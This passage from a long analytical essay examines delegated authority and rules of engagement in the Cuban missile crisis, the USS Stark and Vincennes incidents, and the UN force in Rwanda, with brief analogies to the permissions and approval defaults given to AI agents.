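It is disputed whether Pliyev ever had authority to use tactical nuclear weapons on his own. A signed order of 8 September 1962 from Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, and Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, reserved for the government in Moscow the decision to send Soviet forces into combat (*Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces*, 1962). A second document with the same date would have let Pliyev use the weapons against a US invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. This was very close to the American policy, but Malinovsky never signed the document.

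General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given this permission orally before the commanders left for Cuba. The Archive's editors find this plausible and think Soviet troops would very probably have used the weapons if the Americans had landed. Kramer (1995) maintains in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that Pliyev never had such authority during the crisis. Historians cannot easily verify an oral permission, and Moscow would have found it just as hard to know exactly what each commander thought it covered.

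Soviet leaders discussed the question on the night of 22 October. Rough notes of that meeting, printed with the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union's *Protocol No. 59* (1962), mention using tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne assault, but also an instruction not to use them at first. That day Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without using the nuclear warheads. On 26 October, according to Kramer, Pliyev reported a decision to move warheads closer to the missiles and asked for authority to prepare tactical missiles for launch if the Americans invaded, but Moscow refused both.

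The *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), addressed to Pliyev under his code name, followed on 27 October. In it, Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons from missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow, and asked him to acknowledge receipt. The Archive's editors take this as indirect support for Gribkov, since a ban would be more urgent if someone thought they had permission. But "confirm" also fits if Malinovsky was repeating an existing ban, as Kramer's account implies. The telegram shows what Pliyev was allowed to do after 27 October, but doesn't settle what he was allowed to do before.

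The draft would have allowed Pliyev to fire the weapons if he lost contact with Moscow, but the telegram would have forbidden it, and the Soviet leaders accepted that their troops might lose a battle as a result. They could make this change only because they were still in contact with him. The restriction was also only an order. Kramer found no technical barrier to firing the weapons, although Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command.

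That same day, Soviet troops shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, although their rules let them fire only at attacking aircraft. This showed that orders alone might not be enough. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrongly believed that Fidel Castro had ordered the shootdown. Kramer argues that the crisis strengthened Moscow's preference for central control and led it to add technical locks. US intelligence never detected the tactical warheads during the crisis, so whatever authority Pliyev had could not have deterred an invasion.

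### Submarine B-59

The Soviet Union also sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. One of them, B-59, has become a famous case of a local commander nearly starting a nuclear war. US Navy logs record that American ships tracked the submarine on 27 October, signalled to it with practice depth charges and saw it surface that evening, but what happened on board is less certain.

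The National Security Archive (2022) published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was on B-59. Arkhipov said in 1997 that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired their cannons past the submarine. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who at first could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that a captain in that position could have dived at once and taken the firing for an attack, but he did not say that Savitsky had ordered the nuclear torpedo ready.

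That claim comes from others. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gave one version, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's version, Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans and die, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, placed the incident after B-59 had surfaced. In Ketov's version, Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

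Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the conning tower, and a report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention it. The accounts make it likely that Savitsky came close to preparing the torpedo, but they do not establish how close. They also omit the exact wording of the captain's orders, so B-59 is weak evidence about what a written delegation would do. It is better evidence of how hard it can be for someone under pressure and out of contact to judge whether a war has begun.

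### Objections and replies

Much of the argument in Washington was about this judgement. In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" might start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Words such as "major" and "urgency" are standards in Kaplow's sense, and a commander would have had to apply them within minutes. An early draft similarly limited commanders to the weapons and targets that were "necessary", according to *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* from The President and the Bomb.

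Eisenhower responded by tightening the wording and making sure the readers understood it. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked Thomas Gates, a senior Pentagon official, to brief the commanders until they were all "of one mind" about the letter and the spirit. This was feasible with seven readers, but it still relied on their sharing his view of the risks, and at least one general did not. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if the Soviets were massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The released conditions for retaliation would not have permitted that.

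Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was more worried about accidents. The Air Force had test-fired a long-range missile during the Cuban missile crisis, and in January 1963 McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. The requirement to authenticate an attack was only a partial safeguard, because it could confirm that a nuclear explosion had happened on US soil but might not reveal whether anyone had intended it. McNamara nevertheless recommended the updated instructions in March 1964. The government removed his one comment from the released copy, so his reasons are unclear. A limited-response option added in 1968 reduced the damage such a mistake could do but did not make one less likely.

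Others object that pre-delegation takes the gravest decision a government can make away from elected leaders. Feaver and Geers reply that the alternatives could be worse. By law the presidency would pass to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House and others, but an attack might kill several of them, and few would know the war plans. If command instead passed automatically down through the military, officers who lost and regained contact could give orders as rival presidents. Under pre-delegation, commanders carry out a decision the president made in advance, and the president can set its limits and take back control once communications return. Feaver and Geers admit that regaining control would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

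Keeping every decision at the top does not guarantee control either. Feaver warned the Senate that subordinates find ways around restrictions that stop them from doing their jobs, and that their superiors may not know about or fully understand these workarounds. He preferred reforms that give the president more time to decide, such as better communications and missile defences. In the model, these reforms reduce the chance that a decision comes too late, which reduces the need to delegate.

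## USS Stark and USS Vincennes: rules changed between two disasters

US Navy captains in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s could usually radio their superiors, but an aircraft could reach their ships within minutes, so they had to judge largely for themselves whether an attack had begun. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark held its fire as an Iraqi fighter approached, and the fighter hit it with two missiles, killing 37 of the ship's crew. The US military then revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people.

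### The attack on Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the investigation of the attack. The U.S. Navy (2018) released his findings of fact but blacked out his opinions. Other US forces had been reporting the fighter's position to Stark for about an hour. At about 20:15, the captain, Glenn Brindel, visited the combat information center, where the crew track aircraft and control weapons. He told the officer in charge to watch the fighter closely, and later went to his cabin.

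At 21:03 the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, and the crew expected it to fly past. A radar operator asked permission to send a standard radio warning, but the officer in charge said, "No, wait." Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. The fighter fired its first missile at about 21:07 and its second a minute later. Stark's crew did not ask the pilot to identify himself until then. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second less than 30 seconds after it.

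Stark never fired a weapon. No one was staffing the weapons control officer's post when the fighter began its attack run, and the technician who operated the ship's last-resort anti-missile gun had gone to the toilet. When an ensign went to take over the weapons control post, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair.

The Iraqi pilot had also misidentified the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), a joint US-Iraqi inquiry found that he believed it was inside a war zone declared by Iran, and that it was therefore Iranian or helping Iran. US investigators placed Stark 10 to 15 miles outside the zone, while Iraq insisted it was inside. If the US account is correct, the pilot judged the ship by a simple rule about location but was wrong about where it was.

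### What the rules allowed

The rules in force that night gave captains the right and the responsibility to protect their ships from an attack or an imminent threat of one. A captain could act in self-defence even without guidance. Captains were to ask unidentified aircraft for their identity and intentions, then take stronger steps if they got no reply. One sentence read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

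Sharp therefore concluded that the rules were sufficient for Stark to defend itself without taking the first hit. An article in the May 1988 issue of the U.S. Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* quotes this unclassified conclusion. Sharp instead blamed the captain, who had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership", and a watch team whose readiness for air attack had "disintegrated".

Another ship's actions under the same rules are good evidence for this view. Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself when he was 39 miles away. While they waited, they turned the ship so that they could aim its weapons at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards them, and they did not have to fire.

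The *Proceedings* article nevertheless questions whether Brindel's superiors had led him to expect to need this authority. Iraq was almost an ally, and its air force had flown 330 similar missions in nine months without attacking a US warship. Commanders worried more about mines and the embarrassment of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Briefings did warn of an accidental attack, but the crew saw Iraqi aircraft pass almost daily, and no one used the authority to defend the ship.

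### What changed after Stark

Sharp recorded that the rules changed after the attack but did not give the new wording. The best public account is by Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Crowe wrote that the revised rules "clarified" captains' authority to act once an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Superiors emphasised that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews.

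Captains already had most of this authority, so the clearest change was in emphasis. The released report omits nearly all of the new rules, so we can't tell whether they also widened that authority. The new rules did not let captains retaliate at will. In June, Stars and Stripes (1987) described a report to Congress in which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said captains needed Washington's permission for any force beyond a response to an immediate threat or hostile act. A captain who judged a threat immediate could fire without asking.

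In September 1987 the United States also reissued a warning to pilots. Aircraft near its ships had to be ready to identify themselves by radio, and those that did not answer or behaved threateningly might come under fire. This made it more dangerous for a pilot not to answer, even if the pilot had not heard the call.

Other messages pushed captains in the same direction. In April 1988, ten weeks before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, Stars and Stripes (1988) reported that an unnamed admiral considered reluctance to shoot a greater problem than trigger-happy commanders. That August, Stars and Stripes (1988) described rules that put the safety of ship and crew above everything else, including protecting neutral shipping. Captains who acted to protect their ships could count on their superiors' support.

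### Seven minutes on Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation of the shootdown compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired on Vincennes's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery approached the gunboats, and two of the boats turned towards the American ships. Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, took this as hostile intent and obtained permission to open fire. The ships began firing at 10:13 Iranian time.

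Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Vincennes detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". At about 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. A transponder answers a radar signal with a code. Others repeated the report, and the ship's displays then showed the aircraft as an F-14.

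At 10:21 Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. At 20 miles Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Over the next minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed data to the decision-makers, repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending. Rogers fired two missiles at about 10:24, when it was ten miles away.

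| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Civilian code 6760 throughout | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing, with 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with 7,800 feet in a later report |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots in a later report |
| Path | Inside its air corridor, less than four miles from the centre | Turning towards Montgomery |

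Fogarty could explain some of these differences. The supervisor had read the military code on a separate display whose range he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. He left the range set near the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the display probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

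The reports of a descent are harder to explain, since the coordinator's own screen showed a climb. He may have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out only the range while others took it for altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The main air-defence adviser passed the report to Rogers without checking his own console. He told investigators that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude.

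These mistakes also appeared in the initial official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe first described the airliner as diving and outside its normal corridor.

### The signs of hostile intent

Rogers gave investigators more than a dozen reasons for judging the aircraft hostile. Some were false, because the aircraft was not transmitting a military code, descending or moving into an attack position. Many of the others were true but also fitted an airliner. The aircraft was flying directly towards the ship, but the ship lay almost under its route. The pilot did not answer warnings, but Fogarty thought he was probably busy with two sets of air traffic controllers and not listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

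Some of these signs had been reliable before. On 18 April, during a battle between US and Iranian forces, USS Wainwright had fired at an Iranian F-4 fighter that ignored repeated warnings and kept closing. Vincennes's crew knew that fighters had flown during that battle, and they were in a surface fight themselves when Flight 655 approached.

Evidence that the aircraft was civilian counted for little. The aircraft was in an air corridor and using a civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes did both. It gave off no radar signals, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Fogarty suggested that flying above 25,000 feet was one of the best signs of peaceful intent, but the airliner was on a short route and assigned to 14,000 feet. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise.

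Stark's crew treated an aircraft of unknown intent as harmless until it showed otherwise, while Vincennes's crew presumed one was hostile. In both cases, information that should have changed their minds was available on the ship, but the decision-makers did not notice it in time.

Asking a superior did not correct the mistake, because Rear Admiral Less had no usable live data link to Vincennes and knew only what the crew told him. He agreed that firing on a closing F-14 was acceptable, but he could not verify that the aircraft was an F-14. Escalating a decision can catch a misidentification only if the person reviewing it has independent information.

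### Did the change contribute?

The U.S. Department of Defense report gives direct evidence that Stark influenced Rogers's decision to fire. Fogarty listed "the Stark incident" among the main reasons for the decision, and named it as one of the human factors that investigators had to consider. Crowe added that ships arriving in the Gulf learned early of their duty to defend themselves, and that this was constantly on every commander's mind. Fogarty also found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. If so, the rules permitted him to destroy the aircraft on the information he had, although that information was wrong.

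Other evidence suggests that the rule change was not to blame. A captain who believed that an F-14 was diving at his ship could have fired under the old rules too. Rogers did not rush to use his authority, since he told his superior and then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was under the same command, watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He based this on its course, which would not take it close to Sides, its lack of radar signals, and what an F-14 could do against a ship. Some of his crew identified it as a civilian flight. But Sides was 18 miles from Vincennes and was not fighting gunboats.

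The fight added greatly to the strain. A gun jammed on Vincennes, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks. So many people were using the internal voice circuits that information was hard to pass on. Rogers thought the boats were the more immediate danger and gave them most of his attention. He had less than four minutes between learning of the possible air threat and deciding to fire.

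Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. Crowe argued that the errors were not critical because, even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

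Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but it makes the rules and assumptions look more important. If accurate reports would have led to the same decision, misread data cannot be the main explanation. The decision would have rested on the presumption that an unidentified aircraft was hostile if it kept approaching. It is unclear from the released report whether that presumption began after Stark, but the revised guidance certainly reinforced it.

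The emphasis on early self-defence may also have affected what the crew saw. A May 1989 article on rules of engagement from the U.S. Naval Institute compares Vincennes with a 1939 incident in which British Spitfire pilots shot down British Hurricanes because they expected to meet German fighters. On this view, stress and misread data were partly connected to the change in guidance, because repeated warnings of attack made an attack easier to imagine. The change probably contributed to the shootdown, but the gunfight and the false reports could have caused it even without the change.

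### Missed attacks and false alarms

Comparing expected losses, as in the nuclear case, shows what a change of emphasis can do. Let *p* be the captain's estimate of the chance that an aircraft is about to attack. Holding fire has an expected loss of p × M, where *M* is the loss from a missed attack. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, where *F* is the loss from destroying a harmless aircraft. Firing is better when

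p > F / (F + M).

If the captain considers losing the ship and shooting down a harmless aircraft equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50% probability of attack. If superiors insist that the ship comes first, and the captain counts its loss as four times worse, the threshold falls to 20%. Captains will then fire on some aircraft they think are probably harmless. The new guidance changes the decision only when *p*, the probability of attack, lies between the two thresholds. A captain who is certain that an F-14 is attacking would fire under either threshold, so it matters a great deal that the aircraft is classified accurately.

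When real attacks are rare, lowering the threshold for firing can catch a few more attackers but lead ships to fire on many more harmless aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 aircraft approach US ships and ten intend to attack. A strict test flags 60% of the attackers and 0.1% of the others, so the ships miss four attackers and fire on about ten harmless aircraft. A looser test flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the others, so the ships miss one attacker and fire on about 100 harmless aircraft.

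An investigation of a missed attack draws attention to the three extra attacks that the looser test would stop. Nobody is investigating the 90 extra false alarms, because they have not happened yet. Crews' experience could also mislead them. In the month before the shootdown, US ships issued 150 challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

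Ruth could make the same mistake after her agent fails to warn the security desk. She might amend its list to let it write to anyone in a security emergency. That would prevent a repeat of that failure but make theft easier for anyone who can fake an emergency. Before adopting the change, she could test it on a few months of ordinary mail to see how often it would let something harmful through.

Waiting for a disaster before revising the rules also has drawbacks. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) complained that the Gulf rules had not changed until after the attack on Stark, although more than 200 ships had already been attacked. The Navy could have reconsidered the rules after those earlier attacks, without the pressure of having just lost 37 sailors.

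Fogarty recommended no changes to the rules of engagement after Vincennes. Most of his proposals would have helped crews and pilots identify each other. He wanted altitude shown on the large screens, a transponder display that automatically followed the selected aircraft, and radio warnings that included the aircraft's transponder code. He also suggested that some of the approaching drones in live missile exercises should imitate airliners. Better identification can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold for firing reduces one only by increasing the other. The Joint Chiefs issued revised peacetime rules in October 1988, but the *Proceedings* article that reports this maintains that no written rule can replace the judgement of the person on the scene. It argues that the only clear line is the one an opponent crosses by firing first, which on Stark would have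 been too late.

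## The UN force in Rwanda, 1994: an authority that was never confirmed

Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, had to draft his own rules of engagement. He sent them to UN headquarters in New York in November 1993 and never received a formal reply, whereas the captains in the Persian Gulf had worked under rules that their superiors had approved. In April 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority began killing members of the Tutsi minority and moderate Hutus. About 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days. The UN force, which had about 2,500 troops when the killing began, protected thousands of people but did not stop the massacres.

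The United Nations later appointed an independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden. The Carlsson report, published in December 1999, mainly blamed a lack of resources and political will. It also found that the force and UN headquarters had never been clear with each other about which rules applied.

### Sent to support a peace agreement

In August 1993 the Rwandan government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army led by Tutsi exiles, signed a peace agreement at Arusha in Tanzania. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 872* (1993) created a mission, UNAMIR, to help carry out the agreement "under peaceful conditions with the full cooperation of all the parties". Most of its tasks were to monitor, investigate and report. It was also to contribute to security in Kigali, the capital, within a "weapons-secure area established by the parties".

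The Arusha agreement had described a much more active force, which would track down arms caches and help disarm civilians. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, proposed that UNAMIR help recover weapons, but the Council left this out of the mandate. The force was also smaller than the 4,500 troops Dallaire's survey team had estimated it needed, because UN officials doubted that the Council would approve that many and asked for 2,548.

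### Paragraph 17 and the missing reply

In the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum interview *Major Brent Beardsley*, Dallaire's assistant said that headquarters told the mission to write its own rules of engagement because headquarters was busy with crises in Bosnia, Croatia and Somalia. Beardsley said the drafters expected a traditional peacekeeping mission. But Rwanda had seen ethnic massacres over the previous three years, and the drafters remembered pictures of starving prisoners in Bosnia, so they wanted authority to act if they met anything similar.

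Paragraph 17 of their draft stated that ethnic or political crimes, such as executions and attacks on refugees, would "morally and legally require UNAMIR to use all available means to halt them". Human Rights Watch's *Ignoring Genocide* quotes other passages that let peacekeepers fire to defend people under their protection from direct attack, and directed them to use force when other lives were in mortal danger. The draft was therefore far more permissive than the resolution might suggest, and paragraph 17 was worded as a duty.

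Dallaire sent the draft rules on 23 November 1993. Beardsley recalled that he asked about them roughly once a month and never heard anything. He suspected that nobody had read them or wanted to take responsibility for signing them. General Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser, told Carlsson's inquiry that he thought the draft was good, but that headquarters had no procedure for approving such rules at the time and he regarded them as guidelines.

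Dallaire took the silence as consent and considered the rules to be in effect, which the inquiry thought reasonable. But if Beardsley's memory is right, Dallaire kept asking, which suggests he was not entirely sure. Another senior officer in the force ignored the rules and told the inquiry that they did not fit reality. The default in the Sanremo handbook would not have settled the matter, because it covers actions that a set of rules leaves out, and the doubt here was about whether the whole set applied. Software that asks a person to approve an agent's action needs a fixed way to treat a missing answer, usually as a refusal. The UN had no such convention, so people in the same chain of command could each decide what silence meant.

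### The request to seize weapons

In January 1994 headquarters showed that it could answer quickly. An informant in the Interahamwe, a militia attached to the president's party, told Dallaire's officers that he had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He also offered to show the officers a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire cabled Baril that he intended to act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance on protecting the informant but not on seizing the weapons, so he evidently thought he already had the authority to seize them.

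*The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014) traces the exchange that followed. The cable reached New York at 6:45 p.m. on 10 January, and officials replied that evening, ordering the mission to do nothing until they sent clear guidance. The next day Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the mission's civilian head, warned them that the informant had to distribute the weapons within 24 to 48 hours. Later that day, headquarters refused to allow the raid. The exchange took about a day, whereas headquarters had already left the draft rules unconfirmed for seven weeks.

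Iqbal Riza drafted both replies, which went out in the name of his superior, Kofi Annan, the head of peacekeeping. The refusal, reproduced in Frontline's *The UN's response*, states that the raid "clearly goes beyond the mandate" in Resolution 872. Dallaire and Booh-Booh were to take the matter to President Juvénal Habyarimana and insist that he report within 48 hours on what he had done. The "overriding consideration" in the refusal was to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force. The two men met Habyarimana on 12 January, but he never reported any action. After the meeting, Booh-Booh reported hearing that the president of Habyarimana's party had ordered faster distribution of the militia's weapons.

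Dallaire kept trying, and on 31 January he sent UN headquarters in New York a long memorandum quoting the clause in the Arusha agreement about recovering weapons from civilians. Headquarters answered on 3 February that UNAMIR could only monitor such work. When he proposed joint operations with the Rwandan police later that month, Annan replied that the resolution covered only a weapons-secure area established "by repeat by the parties".

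Headquarters had the stronger case on the mandate's wording. The Council had seen a proposal to let the force recover arms and had dropped it, so Dallaire could not easily bring it back by citing the agreement. Carlsson's inquiry did not criticise this reading of the mandate. It criticised officials because they knew the mandate prevented the force from dealing with a serious danger, yet it found no evidence that they told the Council so and asked it to reconsider.

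The raid probably would not have prevented the genocide. The inquiry thought 135 weapons too few to decide the outcome, and Dobbs points out that most of the killers used machetes and other simple weapons. Dallaire himself had warned that the information might be a trap. Judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda later found some of the informant's claims false and doubted that the militia was collecting arms to exterminate Tutsi. But the refusal did harm, because it showed the militia that the UN would not interfere.

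### What the troops could do in April

On the evening of 6 April someone shot down Habyarimana's plane over Kigali. Within an hour, the Presidential Guard was setting up roadblocks, and by morning soldiers were hunting down opposition politicians. The two parties to the peace agreement were no longer cooperating, but the force remained under the same resolution. The table shows how the limits on protecting other people varied, according to Carlsson's inquiry and Human Rights Watch.

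| Date | Source of the limit | When peacekeepers could use force |
|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | Dallaire's draft rules | To defend themselves and people under their protection, and to stop crimes against humanity |
| 7 April 1994 | Riza, by telephone to Dallaire | Only after someone had fired on them |
| 7 April 1994 | Annan, to the Belgian ambassador | Not to save Belgians, unless the peacekeepers themselves were under threat |
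| 9 April 1994 | Cable on evacuating foreigners | Only in self-defence, although Dallaire could otherwise exceed his mandate if the evacuation required it |

Riza gave his answer at about 9:20 a.m., when Dallaire called to warn that he might need to use force to save the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. Rwandan soldiers found her in a UN compound around 40 minutes later and shot her. That day Rwandan soldiers also captured and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers the UN force had sent to guard her. Some Belgian troops had come to believe that they could almost never legally fire, and some people blame the capture on that belief.

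After those deaths, Dallaire received orders not to risk further losses. He disagreed but passed the orders on. He later complained that operations began with the question of risk, and "if there was risk, the objective was forgotten".

The force could not have done much for long in any case. On 8 April Dallaire and Booh-Booh reported that most units had drinking water for one or two days, rations for at most two, and fuel for two or three. They were shortest of ammunition and small arms. The mission had asked for 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight, of which five were roadworthy. The largest contingent in the capital, more than 900 soldiers from Bangladesh, had little training or equipment. On 7 April it refused to open the gate of its stadium to Belgian peacekeepers trapped outside by a hostile crowd.

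### Were the rules to blame?

On 7 April, Riza and Annan both told people that force allowed by Dallaire's draft was ruled out, which is the best evidence against the rules. Human Rights Watch reports that many Rwandan soldiers and militiamen expected the peacekeepers not to shoot. Killers who expected this had little reason to fear them. Riza later maintained that Dallaire had broad authority and that "nobody would have blamed" troops who fired to save lives. But officers in Rwanda had understood the opposite, and Riza's own instruction on the morning of 7 April supports them.

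However, some guards did not act even when a fairly narrow reading of the draft permitted it. UNAMIR had posted soldiers at the homes of threatened politicians, who were clearly under its protection. At the home of Joseph Kavaruganda, the president of the constitutional court, his wife saw the guards talking with the Rwandan soldiers who had come for him, their weapons on a table beside them. The soldiers broke down the door and took him away. At another politician's house, according to his family, the guards fled before the attackers arrived. Carlsson's inquiry concluded that the draft rules would have allowed the guards to resist, though it accepted that the attackers knew the strength of the guard posts and could bring more men. A post of five soldiers might have faced twenty or thirty.

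Two other episodes help to distinguish what troops were permitted to do from what they were able to do. In the days after the crash, Belgium, France, Italy and the United States ran operations to evacuate foreigners. These troops were far better prepared than most of UNAMIR, but their governments had not sent them to save Rwandans. About 2,000 people had taken shelter with Belgian peacekeepers at a technical school in Kigali. French troops evacuated the foreigners there and refused to take Boniface Ngulinzira, a former foreign minister who had negotiated at Arusha. The Belgians then left on 11 April, and soldiers and militiamen waiting outside massacred many of those who remained, including Ngulinzira.

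Good soldiers had achieved little for Rwandans without orders to protect them. In May the force received a better mandate, but this also achieved little because there were too few soldiers to carry it out. The Security Council had voted on 21 April to cut the force to about 270. On 17 May it reversed itself and authorised 5,500 troops, with a new mandate to help protect civilians. By 25 July, after the Rwandan Patriotic Front had defeated the government and ended the genocide, the force had only 550 troops.

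Political will explains more than the force's small size or the narrow reading of its mandate, because it affected both. Governments that had lost peacekeepers in Somalia did not want another such intervention, so they kept the force small. UN officials read the mandate narrowly partly because they expected those governments to object to a broader reading. When foreigners needed evacuating, headquarters took three days to let Dallaire exceed the mandate, so the text was evidently less rigid than it had seemed in January.

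If headquarters had approved paragraph 17 in December 1993, the force would still have had the same ammunition and the same reluctant contributors, so it probably could not have stopped the genocide across the country. But officers could have trained their troops to use the rule, and Riza would have had to withdraw an approved permission before telling them to wait until someone fired. This might have saved people at the guard posts and in places where crowds had gathered around UN troops. The unclear rules were therefore probably a contributing cause, but a smaller one than the lack of will and equipment.

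### Permission without action

Dallaire sent the same draft to New York again after the killing began. Headquarters did not object to paragraph 17, but the force still did not apply it. Schneider proved that a software monitor cannot compel a program to act, and the draft rules had a similar gap. Although their wording "required" the force to act, it did not say which unit should go where or who would be held responsible for failing to go.

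One case shows how much this left to the judgement of the person on the spot. On 7 April Belgian officers told Lieutenant Luc Lemaire's soldiers to save a Tutsi man, Joseph Habimana, "if possible". About twenty policemen would not let Habimana leave, so Lemaire negotiated, first with them and then at their headquarters. The talks failed, and Lemaire decided the rescue was not possible and took Habimana back home. The order gave him permission to help, but it also let him stop when the risk grew.

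To make action a duty, someone has to strengthen the rule's wording, assign the task, supply the means and check whether the task was done. This would also have given headquarters a reason to answer Dallaire's request, because it could no longer have treated an unconfirmed rule as a plan. Requests can go unanswered because of reluctance or because too many arrive at once, as with driverless taxis that need remote help. A deadline and a named deputy would help in either case.

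### A list written for a different situation

The mandate assumed that both sides wanted peace, and the planners did not prepare for the possibility that one or both did not. *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's report on a conference of former officials and peacekeepers, also concluded that governments had relied entirely on the Arusha agreement and had no backup plan. In August 1993 a UN human rights investigator had published a report suggesting that killings of Tutsi in Rwanda might already amount to genocide, but Dallaire's survey team did not know about it. Dallaire told Carlsson's inquiry that he would have reconsidered the number of troops if he had known.

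On 5 April 1994, the day before the crash, the Council extended the mission's mandate and provided for a review after six weeks if the peace process made no progress. The Secretary-General had also threatened to withdraw the force unless the parties formed a government. But according to the January informant, extremists planned to kill Belgian soldiers to make Belgium withdraw, so the threat of withdrawal could encourage the people who wanted the agreement to fail. Switching off an AI agent whenever its list of permitted actions no longer fits the situation has the same weakness if an attacker benefits from the agent's absence.

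The inquiry recommended that headquarters formally approve all rules of engagement, and that mandates let commanders adapt as circumstances change. Formal approval would have removed the doubt about paragraph 17, but freedom to adapt would have helped only if the commander recognised what had changed. That was difficult even for Dallaire, alarmed as he was. On 2 March, five weeks before the genocide, he told ambassadors that he did not think the recent killings in Kigali were ethnically motivated. After the crash, he and Booh-Booh concentrated on restoring the ceasefire, although most of the victims were civilians, whom a ceasefire between the two armies would not necessarily have protected.

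## Afghanistan, 2009 and 2015: fire support refused and a hospital attacked

Dallaire waited months for an answer about his rules of engagement. American troops in Afghanistan had approved rules and needed only seconds to reach the officers who applied them, yet two of the most closely investigated failures of the war still occurred. At Ganjgal in September 2009, officers refused artillery fire to ambushed troops. In Kunduz in October 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital for half an hour.

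### The tactical directive of July 2009

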